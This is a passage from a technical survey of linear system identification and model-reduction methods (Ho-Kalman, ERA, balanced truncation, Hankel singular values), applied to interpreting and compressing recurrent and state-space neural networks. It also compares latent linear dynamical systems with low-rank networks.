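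Resetting also helps with slow modes. *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) notes that the guarantees for a single run require every eigenvalue to be smaller than 1 in size. These guarantees weaken in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue. This factor is 10 for ρ = 0.9 and 100 for ρ = 0.99. The paper traces the difficulty to using a single run and analyses many separate runs instead.

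One can shorten the regression by including past outputs as well as past inputs. In the worked example,

y(t) = 1.4y(t−1) − 0.45y(t−2) + 2u(t−1) − 1.4u(t−2),

so four coefficients replace a long list of lagged inputs. Juang, Phan and colleagues (1991), in *Identification of Observer/Kalman Filter Markov Parameters*, developed a method of this kind at NASA. It first estimates the Markov parameters of an observer, a model that uses measured outputs to correct its state, and then uses them to build the state-space model.

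### How many coefficients are enough

Tether (1970), in *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data*, pointed out that Ho's original algorithm assumes an infinite list of exact coefficients and the existence of a finite-dimensional model. Tether and Kalman both extended the algorithm to finite lists. If adding one more row or one more column leaves the rank of the table unchanged, then exactly one infinite continuation of the list keeps that rank, and the algorithm finds the minimal realisation of that continuation.

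Passing this test can mean very little, because any four numbers whose 2 × 2 table has rank 2 pass it automatically and yield a model of order 2. In the worked example, the fifth coefficient is the first that could have proved the model wrong. The model correctly predicts it as 1.4 × 0.854 − 0.45 × 1.06 = 0.7186, but later coefficients could still have differed from the model's predictions.

Delays show most clearly how the length of a recording can change the model's order. Kalman gives the example of a response that stays at zero until its last recorded value, the r-th. With one input and one output, a model needs at least r state variables to reproduce it. If a network first responds to a pulse after 50 steps, a 49-step recording contains only zeros and gives a model of order 0. Recording one more step raises the order to 50.

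A slow mode with a small output weight is harder to notice, because a short recording can miss it even if it dominates the late response. Suppose the output of the example were h₁ + h₂ + 0.01h₃. The third unit would add only 0.01 to a first coefficient of about 2, but after about 48 steps it would contribute more than h₁.

For tasks of limited length, a finite list of coefficients may be enough. Tether shows that a model matching the first N coefficients after D gives the correct output at each of the first N steps after the input starts, for every input sequence, if the system starts from rest. A surrogate for a linear network that reads at most 200 words therefore needs to match only the first 200 coefficients. Tether also proposed using the method to approximate the transient response of nonlinear systems.

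### Noisy coefficients

Noise destroys the exact dependence between columns. Rounding the example's coefficients to 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.85 and 0.72 raises the rank of the 3 × 3 table from 2 to 3. Juang (1986), in *Mathematical Correlation of Modal Parameter Identification Methods via System Realization Theory*, lists measurement noise, nonlinearity and computer rounding as reasons why real tables usually have full rank, and argues that the model should reproduce a smoothed version of the data and leave the noise out.

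The singular values of the exact table are 3.64, 0.139 and 0, and those of the rounded table are 3.64, 0.138 and 0.004. The value 0.004 is about the size of the rounding errors. Kung's version of the algorithm, which De Schutter describes, keeps the significant singular values, sets the rest to zero and applies Ho's steps to the resulting truncated table. This table is generally no longer an exact Hankel matrix, so the model's coefficients differ slightly from its entries. Choosing the model's order means deciding which singular values are significant.

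The eigensystem realisation algorithm (ERA), which NASA engineers developed to study vibrations in flexible structures, is the best-known method of this type. It keeps the largest r singular values and computes

A = Σ^−½UᵀH₊VΣ^−½,

where U, Σ and V now contain only the retained parts. C is the first row of UΣ^½, and B is the first column of Σ^½Vᵀ.

Small rounding errors in the coefficients can noticeably change the estimated time constants. With only the first four rounded coefficients, the 2 × 2 calculation gives eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.47 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The only inaccurate coefficient is 0.85, which should be 0.854, yet the longer time constant falls by a fifth, from 9.5 steps to 7.6. Applying ERA to the 3 × 3 table, with a sixth rounded coefficient of 0.62 for the shifted matrix, gives closer eigenvalues of 0.91 and 0.52, but the longer time constant is now a step too long.

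Engineers have adapted ERA in several ways that suit trained networks:

- **Long memories.** *Reduced order models for control of fluids using the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm* (2009) fills the table with only every P-th coefficient and uses the coefficients one step later for the shifted table. With P = 20, a 51 × 51 table covers about 2,000 steps.
- **Many channels.** A table covering 100 past steps of a 300-number word vector has 30,000 columns. The software in *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction with pyMOR* (2026) can project inputs and outputs onto fewer combinations before applying ERA.
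- **Measurement noise.** Juang and Cooper replaced the responses with correlations between them, which reduced the bias from noise in a simulated structure. When they let ordinary ERA start with too many state variables and then truncate, the two methods did about equally well.

### Subspace identification

Subspace identification starts from records of inputs and outputs, so it suits a researcher who has logs of a network's behaviour but cannot send it pulses. Like the Hankel matrix method, it uses the fact that the past of a linear system affects its future only through n numbers. A typical version regresses blocks of future outputs on past inputs and outputs, while accounting for future inputs. The part predicted from the past has rank n, apart from noise, and its SVD gives an estimate of the state at each time. Ordinary least squares then uses these states to estimate A, B, C and D.

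The main alternative is to adjust the matrices directly to minimise the model's prediction errors. De Schutter explains that this usually requires an iterative search, which can get stuck at a poor solution. Subspace methods avoid the search and run faster, but their estimates are not optimal.

*Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods* (He, Ziemann et al., 2025) derives how much data such methods need for a given accuracy. It bounds the error of the regression, then of the SVD, and finally of the recovered matrices. The analysis covers open-loop experiments, in which the inputs do not depend on earlier outputs. A language model meets this condition when it processes a fixed text, but not when the words it generates are fed back as input.

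### What the guarantees require

The guarantees for Ho-Kalman all depend on the smallest nonzero singular value of the true Hankel matrix. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), the error in the estimated coefficients must be smaller than this value. *Finite Sample Performance Analysis of MIMO Systems Identification* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for systems with multiple inputs and outputs. If the error is larger, noise can hide the weakest part of the state.

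Similar time constants make this condition hard to meet. The 2 × 2 table for eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 has a smallest singular value of 0.053. Replacing 0.5 with 0.85 reduces it to 0.0007, so the coefficients would have to be about 75 times more accurate. A longer table helps, but two modes that decay at nearly the same rate are still hard to tell apart.

Oymak and Ozay prove that if the error in the Hankel matrix is at most a quarter of the smallest singular value, the recovered matrices approach the true balanced ones, up to a rotation, as the error shrinks. The rounded example with four coefficients meets this condition. Their formula guarantees only that the error in A is below about 1,200, but the eigenvalues moved by less than 0.03. The bound covers worst-case errors and has large constants, so it shows how accuracy depends on the data but is too loose to use as an error bar.

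Their result on the amount of data is more encouraging. For a stable system without noise in its state, the number of samples needed to estimate the whole impulse response depends on how slowly the response decays and on the number of inputs and outputs, but not on the number of state variables. A linear network with 1,000 units would need no more data than one with 10 units if both had the same memory and the same number of inputs and outputs.

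Oymak and Ozay also simulated systems with five state variables and eigenvalues drawn between 0 and 0.9. Windows of 18 steps gave the best models without noise, but windows of 6, 12 and 18 steps performed similarly when noise was added, and performance fell least with the shortest window as the noise grew. None of these systems had an eigenvalue near 0.99, so the simulations provide little evidence about the slow modes that matter most in trained networks.

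*Efficient learning of hidden state LTI state space models of unknown order* (2022) bounds the estimation errors when the order is unknown. *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (2025) studies errors in the estimated eigenvalues, which an interpreter would use to calculate the network's time constants.

All these guarantees assume that the data come from a linear system plus random noise, so they can understate the error for a nonlinear network, as Schoukens and Ljung found with the standard formulas.

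## Choosing the number of latent dimensions

The rank of an exact Hankel matrix gives the order of the smallest exact model, but that order is rarely useful for a trained network. Training almost never sets a connection to exactly zero, so a linear layer with 256 state variables usually has rank 256, even if most state directions barely affect the output. A smaller model therefore introduces some error. Balanced truncation, which Moore introduced in 1981, ranks state directions by how much they contribute to the input-output behaviour and limits the error from dropping the lowest-ranked ones.

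### Gramians and Hankel singular values

Two matrices called Gramians turn the rank tests for controllability and observability into graded measures. They exist for any stable model, meaning one in which every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size:

W_c = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

W_o = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + …

The controllability Gramian W_c measures how strongly inputs drive each direction in state space. If the inputs are white noise (independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1), W_c is the covariance matrix of the state. The observability Gramian W_o measures how strongly each direction affects the output. If the model starts in state x and receives no input, the sum of its squared outputs over all time steps is xᵀW_o x.

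W_c and W_o can be computed without adding up the infinite sums. Multiplying W_c by A on the left and Aᵀ on the right gives the same sum without its first term, BBᵀ, so W_c = AW_cAᵀ + BBᵀ. This is a discrete Lyapunov equation, which standard software solves in time proportional to n³. W_o satisfies a similar equation.

The Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o, the product of the two Gramians. Dahleh and Verghese, in *Balanced Realization*, treat them as invariants of the system because they stay the same when a change of state coordinates alters both Gramians. They are also the singular values of the infinite Hankel matrix. For the model with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 in the previous section, they are 5.98 and 0.62, well above the singular values of its 3 × 3 table.

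### Balanced truncation and its error bound

In balanced coordinates, both Gramians equal Σ, the diagonal matrix of Hankel singular values. To find these coordinates, one factors the Gramians as W_c = L_cL_cᵀ and W_o = L_oL_oᵀ and computes the SVD L_oᵀL_c = UΣVᵀ. The matrix T = L_cVΣ^−½ then converts balanced coordinates into the original ones. Balanced truncation rewrites the model as (T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B, CT, D) and keeps only the first r state variables.

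The reduced model is stable if σᵣ is larger than σᵣ₊₁, and its output ŷ satisfies

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)‖u‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps and channels. Repeated values count only once. The largest possible ratio of ‖y − ŷ‖ to ‖u‖ is the worst-case gain error. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits the bound to Enns and the stability result to Pernebo and Silverman, both for continuous time. Al-Saggaf and Franklin, in *An Error Bound for a Discrete Reduced Order Model*, derived a bound for models that run in discrete steps, as recurrent networks do.

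Reducing the previous section's model from two state variables to one discards σ₂ = 0.62, so the worst-case error is at most 1.24. The actual worst-case error is 1.04, compared with a gain of 12 for the full model. However, the remaining eigenvalue, 0.847, has a time constant of 6.0 steps, which matches neither of the original time constants, 9.5 and 1.4 steps.

Modal truncation avoids this problem by deleting some modes and leaving the others unchanged. Keeping only the 0.9 mode preserves the time constant of 9.5 steps but raises the worst-case error to 2. Balanced truncation is therefore better here for reproducing outputs, while modal truncation is better for reporting how long the network retains information.

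One way to choose r is to set a tolerance for the error and keep enough state variables to bring the bound within it. A common alternative is to keep a fixed share of the sum of the singular values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* takes the smallest r for which the r largest singular values add up to at least a fraction 1 − τ of the full sum, which limits the worst-case error to 2τ times the full sum.

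Both rules assume that the Gramians are known and that sequences can be any length. *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) derives error terms for reductions that use approximate Gramians. If only the first τ steps of a response matter, one can restrict the Gramians to those steps. The error bound then needs extra terms, which *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) derives.

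### Why principal components can mislead

Principal component analysis (PCA) of the hidden state is the usual way to count a network's dimensions. For a linear model driven by white noise, the principal components are the eigenvectors of W_c and do not depend on W_o, which is why PCA would have picked out the third unit in the previous section. PCA can also be misleading when every direction affects the output.

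Consider two separate modes of the form x' = ax + bu, y = cx, each with its own white-noise input and its own output. Each mode has state variance b²/(1 − a²), Hankel singular value |bc|/(1 − a²), and worst-case gain |bc|/(1 − |a|). When a is positive, a long enough constant input gets arbitrarily close to this gain.

| | Slow mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.9, 1, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.1, 1 |
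| Share of state variance | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Hankel singular value | 0.053 | 0.133 |
| Worst-case gain error if dropped | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bound on that error | 0.105 | 0.267 |

PCA would keep only the slow mode and describe the system as one-dimensional, even though the fast mode produces 96% of the output variance. Dropping the fast mode causes twice the worst-case error of dropping the slow one. The slow mode's large variance also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Measuring its state in units 100 times larger changes b to 0.01 and c to 1, which reduces its share of the state variance to 4% but leaves its Hankel singular value unchanged.

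Hankel singular values depend on the units of the inputs and outputs. If the fast mode's input were typically a fifth as large as the slow mode's, its effective value would be 0.027 and the ranking would reverse. The inputs should therefore be scaled to their usual size before the values are compared.

The bound can also be fairly tight, as the table shows. For a single mode with positive a, it exceeds the true error by a factor of 2/(1 + a), which is only 1.05 for the slow mode. In continuous time, the bound is exact whenever only one distinct value is discarded. *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems* (Opmeer and Reis, 2014) proves that, for a class of symmetric continuous-time systems, the error is at least twice the sum of the discarded values divided by the number of inputs.

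Trained language models show a similar gap between variance and effect. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) examined five versions of Mamba-2, a language model built from recurrent layers, with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In a typical part of the state, one direction held 87–93% of the energy (the mean squared size of the state). That direction mostly tracked a running average of what the layer had written to its state. The energy of the output was spread over about ten times as many directions, so a PCA of the state would have missed most of the directions that contributed to the output.

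### Activity, weights and dynamics can differ in dimension

Researchers also call a network low-dimensional when its weight matrix has low rank or when its activity follows a few latent variables, but these two properties do not always occur together.

*High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that has two latent variables but whose activity spans infinitely many linear dimensions. The units are placed at random on a ring, and the weight between two units is a shifted cosine of the angle between them, which gives a weight matrix of rank 2. In the limit of infinitely many units, two numbers describe the inputs to all of them, and the point with these two coordinates settles into rotating around a circle. Each unit applies a step function to its input, so it is either on or off.

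Before the step function, the activity lies in a plane. After it, the principal components come in pairs of equal variance, and the variance falls from pair to pair in proportion to 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on. The first two components account for 81% of the variance, but reaching 99% takes about 40. The network has no noise, so the long tail comes entirely from the step function.

The rate at which the variances fall does not reveal the number of latent variables either. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that for d latent variables spread evenly over a sphere, the n-th variance falls as n^−α with

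α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1),

where p is 0 for step functions and 1 for ReLUs. Two latent variables with step functions give α = 2, and so do four with ReLUs. Someone studying a trained network has an advantage here, because they know the activation function and can apply PCA to the inputs of the units instead of their outputs.

Neuroscientists cannot do this directly, so Schmutz and colleagues fitted a model that predicts one set of neurons from another through a small number of latent variables and a simple nonlinearity. In recordings of about 19,000 neurons per session from mouse visual cortex, a few latent variables were enough to explain spontaneous activity and responses to moving gratings, but not responses to natural images.

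High-dimensional activity can also arise in a linear network whose weights are close to rank one. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, Wan and Rosenbaum (2026) gave every unit its own random input and used the weights W = c·uuᵀ plus small random terms, where u is a vector of length 1 and c = −10. For a steady input x, the response is (I − W)⁻¹x. Without the random terms, the network multiplies inputs along u by 1/(1 − c) = 1/11 and leaves inputs orthogonal to u unchanged. The response therefore had almost as many dimensions as the input, and it varied least along u, the direction that dominated the weights. Wan and Rosenbaum call this low-rank suppression.

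The result changes if the dominant part of the weights is c·uvᵀ, with v at right angles to u. An input along v then produces a response along u that is about ten times as large. In Wan and Rosenbaum's simulation, one component of the response accounted for over 40% of the variance and no other for more than 2%. Their general condition for high-dimensional responses depends on how the dominant weights' row space and column space compare, and these coincide for uuᵀ but not for uvᵀ.

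Wan and Rosenbaum assume that the network stays near a stable fixed point and has no eigenvalues close to 1. Networks trained to remember often have such eigenvalues, and Wan and Rosenbaum note that these can produce low-dimensional activity in a different way.

The order of a linear surrogate depends on its input channels as well as the recorded outputs. If the recurrent weights are exactly c·uuᵀ and a single input channel enters along a vector b, the state stays in the plane spanned by b and u, so two state variables are enough for any number of units. If every unit has its own input and output, the minimal order equals the number of units.

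Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, found the opposite mismatch, with low-dimensional activity and high-dimensional weights. They trained networks of 100 tanh units, and fewer than ten principal components captured over 95% of the variance in activity. Yet when they rebuilt one network's weight matrix from its largest singular components, they needed 88 to restore its performance on context-dependent integration. Adding components did not always help, as the network answered a certain type of trial correctly with 60 components but incorrectly with 61.

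Krause and colleagues then ranked directions in the weights by how much removing each one changed the network's next state, measured at points along its usual trajectories. They called the highest-ranked directions operative dimensions, and 15 of them were enough to restore performance. On a sine-wave generation task, 29 were enough, compared with 86 singular components. The ranking worked much less well when they measured the changes at random states. Operative dimensions preserve the network's trajectories as well as its outputs, so their number can exceed the order of a surrogate that only has to match outputs.

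### Compressing trained linear layers

Several recent sequence models contain layers whose recurrence is exactly linear, with nonlinear functions between the layers. Balanced truncation applies directly to each such layer, but its error bound covers only that layer's output, not the whole network's. Ezoe and Sato applied it to diagonal layers in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (2024) to get a starting point for retraining a smaller model.

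Layers trained in the usual way turn out to compress badly. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that their Hankel singular values fall slowly, so no much smaller linear model can match them closely. They therefore added the sum of all the Hankel singular values to the training loss, which pushes many of them towards zero. The individual values are not always differentiable, because they can cross during training, but Schwerdtner and colleagues proved that their sum is. The following accuracies are for networks from which they removed 80% of the state variables after training:

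| Task | State variables per layer | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 images | 384 → 77 | 21.1% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 128 → 26 | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| IMDb reviews | 192 → 38 | 51.3% | 87.0% |
| Path-X (are two points connected?) | 256 → 51 | 50.2% | 54.0% |

The sizes after the cut are averages across layers. Guessing would score about 10% on the two image tasks and 50% on the other two. On Path-X, whose sequences are 16,384 steps long, the penalty helped only with milder cuts. After removing 60% of the state, accuracy was 87.7% with the penalty and 56.1% with ordinary training.

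On IMDb, training with the penalty produced a network that needs only 38 state variables per layer, while an ordinary network of the same design became useless when cut to that size. The number of large Hankel singular values therefore describes one trained network, not the difficulty of its task. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that the penalty must be applied during training, because no linear change of coordinates alters the Hankel singular values, so it cannot help someone who has to interpret an existing network.

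*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* applies balanced truncation a few times early in training and lets the network adapt after each cut. On CIFAR-10, a network that kept all 384 state variables reached 86.5% accuracy. One that shrank from 384 to about 93 reached 85.7%, while one trained with 93 from the start reached only 81.8%. On handwritten digits, shrinking from 256 to about 13 gave 95.9%, while training with about 13 from the start gave 92.6%. The extra state variables thus helped the network find a good solution during training, even though they were later removed.

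Starting large brought no such benefit on IMDb. Networks that shrank from 192 to 95 state variables scored 82.2%, compared with 82.7% for networks trained at 95. The paper also tested a penalty on the Hankel singular values, which slowed training on handwritten digits about 16-fold and lowered accuracy. Schwerdtner and colleagues designed their layers so that the penalty would take less computation, so this result does not show how their own method compares.

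According to *AIRE-Prune* (2026), balanced truncation destroys the diagonal form of A that makes these layers fast. Schwerdtner and colleagues restore that form by diagonalising the reduced matrix, which gives a new set of eigenvalues.

### Layers that change with their input

Mamba and Mamba-2 are called selective because the matrices that write to the state and read from it change with every token. No fixed linear model describes such a layer, so the error bound does not apply. Shang and colleagues still found a useful ranking of the state dimensions by averaging BBᵀ and CCᵀ over 4,096 tokens of text and using these averages in place of the Gramians. They could change coordinates without altering the model's behaviour because Mamba-2 multiplies a whole block of its state by the same number at each step.

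Each layer's state size can be based on that layer's own singular values. Halving the average state size this way, from 128 to 64 dimensions per layer, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by an average of 0.3 points. The compressed models kept 97% of the original models' ability to recall a five-digit number from earlier in the text.

At a quarter of the original state size, allocating dimensions by singular values kept 77% of recall, while giving every layer the same size kept only 5%. Most of the recall in these models depended on about three layers, which had some of the most slowly falling singular values. Perplexity barely reflected the loss of recall. For the smallest model, two allocations differed by 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. At half the original state size, however, that model was worse at predicting the last word of a passage with allocation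 by singular values than with equal layer sizes. A surrogate of a given size therefore has to be tested on each behaviour it should preserve.

A fixed set of dimensions also hides changes in which dimensions matter from one text to another. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) calculated how much each mode contributed to the output of Mamba layers on passages of prose, code and technical text, and found that the important modes changed with the passage. In the most affected layers, keeping the best fixed half of the modes, chosen on other passages, gave about twice the output error of keeping a half chosen for the passage itself. Slow modes moved in and out of the important set most often.

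Bhattacharya traced most of the variation in important modes between passages to the matrix that writes the input into the state. Replacing this matrix with its average made the important modes nearly the same for every passage, whereas fixing the step size, which controls how fast the state decays, had almost no effect. In the smallest Mamba model, keeping a fixed half of the modes raised perplexity from 12.4 to 14.2. Choosing which half to keep for each passage lowered it to 11.8, but this required reading the passage in advance. Choosing the modes from the first half of a passage and testing on the second half gave only a quarter of that improvement over the fixed choice.

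Ranking the modes by approximate Hankel singular values gave a perplexity of 14.5, slightly worse than ranking them by their contribution to the output. Bhattacharya deleted existing modes without first changing coordinates, so this is not a test of full balanced truncation.

### Gramians for feedforward networks

Moon's *From Black-Box to White-Box* extends these measures to feedforward networks by stacking all the hidden units into one state and linearising around a chosen input. These networks have no recurrence, so A = 0 and the Gramians reduce to BBᵀ and CᵀC. B holds the derivatives of the hidden units with respect to the input, and C holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer.

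With A = 0, the Hankel singular values are the singular values of CB, the derivative of the output with respect to the input. A network with one input therefore has at most one nonzero value, however many hidden units it has. The values measure the network's local sensitivity, but not its memory or how many hidden units the computation needs.

The scores for individual units can also be misleading. Moon's smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, one output and hand-chosen weights. The first hidden layer affects the output only through the second, so its entries in the matrix C are zero. Its units therefore have zero observability, even though the network could not work without them. Moon's overall importance score comes from the eigenvectors of BBᵀCᵀC, and with one input the only relevant eigenvector is B itself. The score then depends only on how strongly the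 input moves each unit, and a unit in the first layer receives about two-thirds of the total importance despite having zero observability.

Moon's other example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and two outputs. Moon presents both examples as a starting point for work on larger models.

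## Whether recorded hidden activity is Markov

The Ho-Kalman algorithm and balanced truncation build a surrogate from a network's inputs and outputs. A researcher who has also recorded the hidden units can fit a linear model to those recordings. Neuroscientists often do this, because they rarely know all the inputs to the cells they record. Two common models are the latent linear dynamical system (latent LDS), whose noisy readout represents the recorded activity, and the linear low-rank network, in which the recorded units drive one another directly.

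Valente and colleagues worked out when one of these models can be converted into the other. Both produce low-dimensional activity, but conversion depends on whether the recorded activity has the Markov property.

### Why a noisy readout depends on its whole past

Without inputs, the two models are

x' = Ax + w,  y = Cx + v  (latent LDS)

y' = Jy + ε,  J = MNᵀ  (low-rank network)

where y is the recorded activity, and M and N each have r columns. The noise terms w, v and ε are Gaussian and drawn afresh at each step, with covariances Q, R and P. In the network, noise in y affects later activity through J. In the latent LDS, the observation noise v affects one reading and then disappears.

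For the network, the best forecast of the next reading is Jy(t), and earlier readings cannot improve it. For the latent LDS, the best forecast comes from the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate x̂ of the hidden state. At each step the filter moves the old estimate forward to Ax̂, compares the reading this implies with the actual one, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference:

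x̂(t) = Ax̂(t−1) + K(y(t) − CAx̂(t−1)) = (I − KC)Ax̂(t−1) + Ky(t).

The gain K is VCᵀ(CVCᵀ + R)⁻¹, where V is the covariance of the error in the prediction Ax̂. It settles to a constant after enough steps. Substituting the equation into itself then gives

x̂(t) = Ky(t) + (I − KC)AKy(t−1) + ((I − KC)A)²Ky(t−2) + …

The forecast of the next reading is CAx̂(t), so it generally gives some weight to every earlier reading.

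The effect can be large, as in the case of a single recorded unit with A = 0.97, Q = 0.1, R = 2 and C = 1. The hidden variable has a time constant of 33 steps, but the noise in each reading has a larger variance than the hidden variable (2 against 1.69). The gain settles at 0.18, and each earlier reading gets 0.80 times the weight of the one after it. The latest reading therefore has only 20% of the total weight, and the last ten have 90%. The forecast from all past readings accounts for 34% of the variance of the next reading, while the best forecast from the latest reading alone accounts for 20%.

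### The best one-step network

One can still look for the network that comes closest to a given latent LDS. Valente and colleagues chose the one that matches the joint distribution of each pair of successive readings. Let Σ be the long-run covariance of x. The covariance of a reading is then CΣCᵀ + R, and its covariance with the next reading is CAΣCᵀ, because the observation noise at the two steps is independent. Regressing each reading on the previous one gives

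J = CAΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ + R)⁻¹.

The rank of J is at most the number of latent variables, so the result is a low-rank network. Setting its noise covariance to the covariance of the regression residuals makes the network match the covariance of the readings at lags 0 and 1. It has no free parameters left to match longer lags.

With the numbers above, Σ = 0.1/(1 − 0.97²) = 1.69, so J = 0.97 × 1.69/3.69 = 0.44. Both models have a covariance of 1.64 at lag 1. At lag 2 the true covariance is 0.97² × 1.69 = 1.59, but the network's is 0.44² × 3.69 = 0.73. Each further lag multiplies the network's covariance by 0.44 and the true covariance by 0.97.

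This mismatch also provides a test for recorded data, which is to regress each reading on the two before it. In this example, the weights are 0.32 on the newer reading and 0.29 on the older one. In data from a one-unit linear network, the weight on the older reading would be zero, apart from sampling error.

More units help, because averaging over them cancels independent noise. Valente and colleagues compared autocorrelations for 3, 20 and 100 units with the same A, Q and R. The following values apply if every unit has a loading of 1, meaning that each entry of C is 1:

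| Recorded units | KC | Covariance at lag 2 | Time constant (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 1.57 | 24 |
| True latent LDS | – | 1.59 | 33 |

With 100 units, the covariance at lag 2 is only about 1% too low, but the time constant is still more than a quarter too short. The covariance error compounds at each lag and reaches 31% by lag 33. Getting the time constant within 10% of the true value would take about 350 units. Estimating how long a network retains information therefore requires a stricter test than agreement over the first few lags.

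### When the latest reading is enough

Every term after the first in the expansion of x̂(t) contains the factor I − KC. If KC = I, these terms vanish, the latest reading determines the estimate, and the one-step network is exact. This happens in two cases, and a third approaches it:

- **No observation noise.** If R = 0 and different latent states always produce different activity, y determines x exactly.
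- **Noise orthogonal to the latent subspace.** Suppose two units both have a loading of 1, and the noise adds some amount to one and subtracts the same amount from the other. Their average is then exactly x, however large the noise.
- **Many units per latent variable.** One can rewrite KC as (V⁻¹ + CᵀR⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀR⁻¹C. If the units have independent noise and similar loadings, CᵀR⁻¹C grows in proportion to their number, so KC approaches I.

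The third case requires the noise to average out. If the units share a noise source that affects them in the same pattern as a latent variable, recording more units will not remove the noise.

In the first two cases, J has the same nonzero eigenvalues as A, so a researcher can read the time constants from either model. Otherwise, the one-step fit generally misrepresents the latent dynamics, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. In the one-unit example, even an infinitely long recording would give 0.44 instead of 0.97.

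### Turning a low-rank network into a latent LDS

The reverse conversion works much more generally. Take the space spanned by the columns of M and N together, let the columns of C be an orthonormal basis for it, and define the latent variables as x = Cᵀy. The recurrence uses y only through Nᵀy, and N lies inside this space, so x contains everything the recurrence needs:

x' = CᵀJCx + Cᵀε.

M also lies inside the space, so the recurrence never adds activity outside it. The remaining activity, y − Cx, is therefore the part of the latest noise outside the space, (I − CCᵀ)ε. This part does not affect the next step, so it can serve as the observation noise v.

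A standard latent LDS also requires v to be independent of the noise that drives x. Here both are parts of the same ε, so they are independent only if

CᵀP(I − CCᵀ) = 0.

In other words, the noise inside the space must be uncorrelated with the noise outside it. This condition holds if every unit has independent noise of the same size, but it can fail if some units are noisier than others. When it holds, the observation noise is orthogonal to the latent subspace, as in the second case above, so the activity remains Markov.

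M and N have r columns each, so together they span at most 2r dimensions. This is why, as Valente and colleagues showed, a network of rank r needs at most 2r latent variables. If M and N span the same space, as they do when J is symmetric, r latent variables are enough.

A two-unit network of rank 1 shows that the bound can be reached:

y₁' = 0.8y₂ + ε₁,  y₂' = ε₂,

with independent noise of variance 1. The covariance between y₁ and the previous value of y₂ is 0.8, while the covariance between y₂ and the previous value of y₁ is 0. In a latent LDS with one latent variable and loadings c₁ and c₂, both covariances would equal AΣc₁c₂, so they could not differ. Two latent variables are needed, one for each unit. The weight matrix has rank 1 because only y₂ influences the future, but a model of the recording must also account for y₁, where that influence appears.

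A different choice of latent variables avoids the condition on P. Let s be the previous step's value of Nᵀy, and let η = Nᵀε be the noise that affects the next step. Regressing ε on η splits ε into a part Gη that η predicts and a remainder v that is independent of η. Then y = Ms + Gη + v, and the next value of s is NᵀMs + η. This is a latent LDS with 2r latent variables, s and η, and it works for any noise covariance.

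The factor of two arises because a standard latent LDS keeps its two noise sources separate. If the same noise may enter both the state and the reading, s alone is enough:

s' = NᵀMs + Nᵀε,  y = Ms + ε.

This model has r state variables. A Hankel matrix of the covariances at lags 1, 2, 3 and so on would also have rank at most r, because all of these covariances pass through the r columns of M. So a count of 2r latent variables does not mean that the network carries 2r numbers from one step to the next.

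If a known input reaches the units along a direction outside the span of M and N, the surrogate must either include that direction among its latent variables or pass the input directly to the reading.

### Recording only some of the units

*Low-rank network models of neural computations* (Valente, 2022) extends the comparison to networks in which only some units are recorded. In the equation y = Ms + Gη + v, leaving a unit out of the recording deletes one row from M, G and v but doesn't change the latent variables or their dynamics. A partly recorded low-rank network is therefore still exactly a latent LDS with at most 2r latent variables.

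A network made up of only the recorded units has no such guarantee. For example, suppose

y₁' = y₂ + ε₁,  y₂' = 0.9y₂ + ε₂,

and only y₁ is recorded. Each value of y₁ is the previous value of y₂ plus fresh noise, so y₁ is a noisy readout of a hidden variable with a time constant of 9.5 steps. A latent LDS with one latent variable describes it exactly. If the noise terms have variance 1, the best one-unit network has a weight of 0.76 and a time constant of 3.6 steps. The complete network is Markov and has no observation noise, but the missing unit makes the recording look like a noisy latent LDS.

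Measurements at single moments may not reveal that units are missing. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* that, in a symmetric network, effective weights among the recorded units can account for the influence of the unrecorded ones. A smaller network with these weights has the right covariance at any one moment, but the two networks can still differ in how their activity is correlated over time.

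### How a good fit can suggest the wrong mechanism

A latent LDS is guaranteed to represent a partly recorded network only if it has enough latent variables. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested what happens when there are only a few. They built two linear networks that both add up an input over time, but in different ways.

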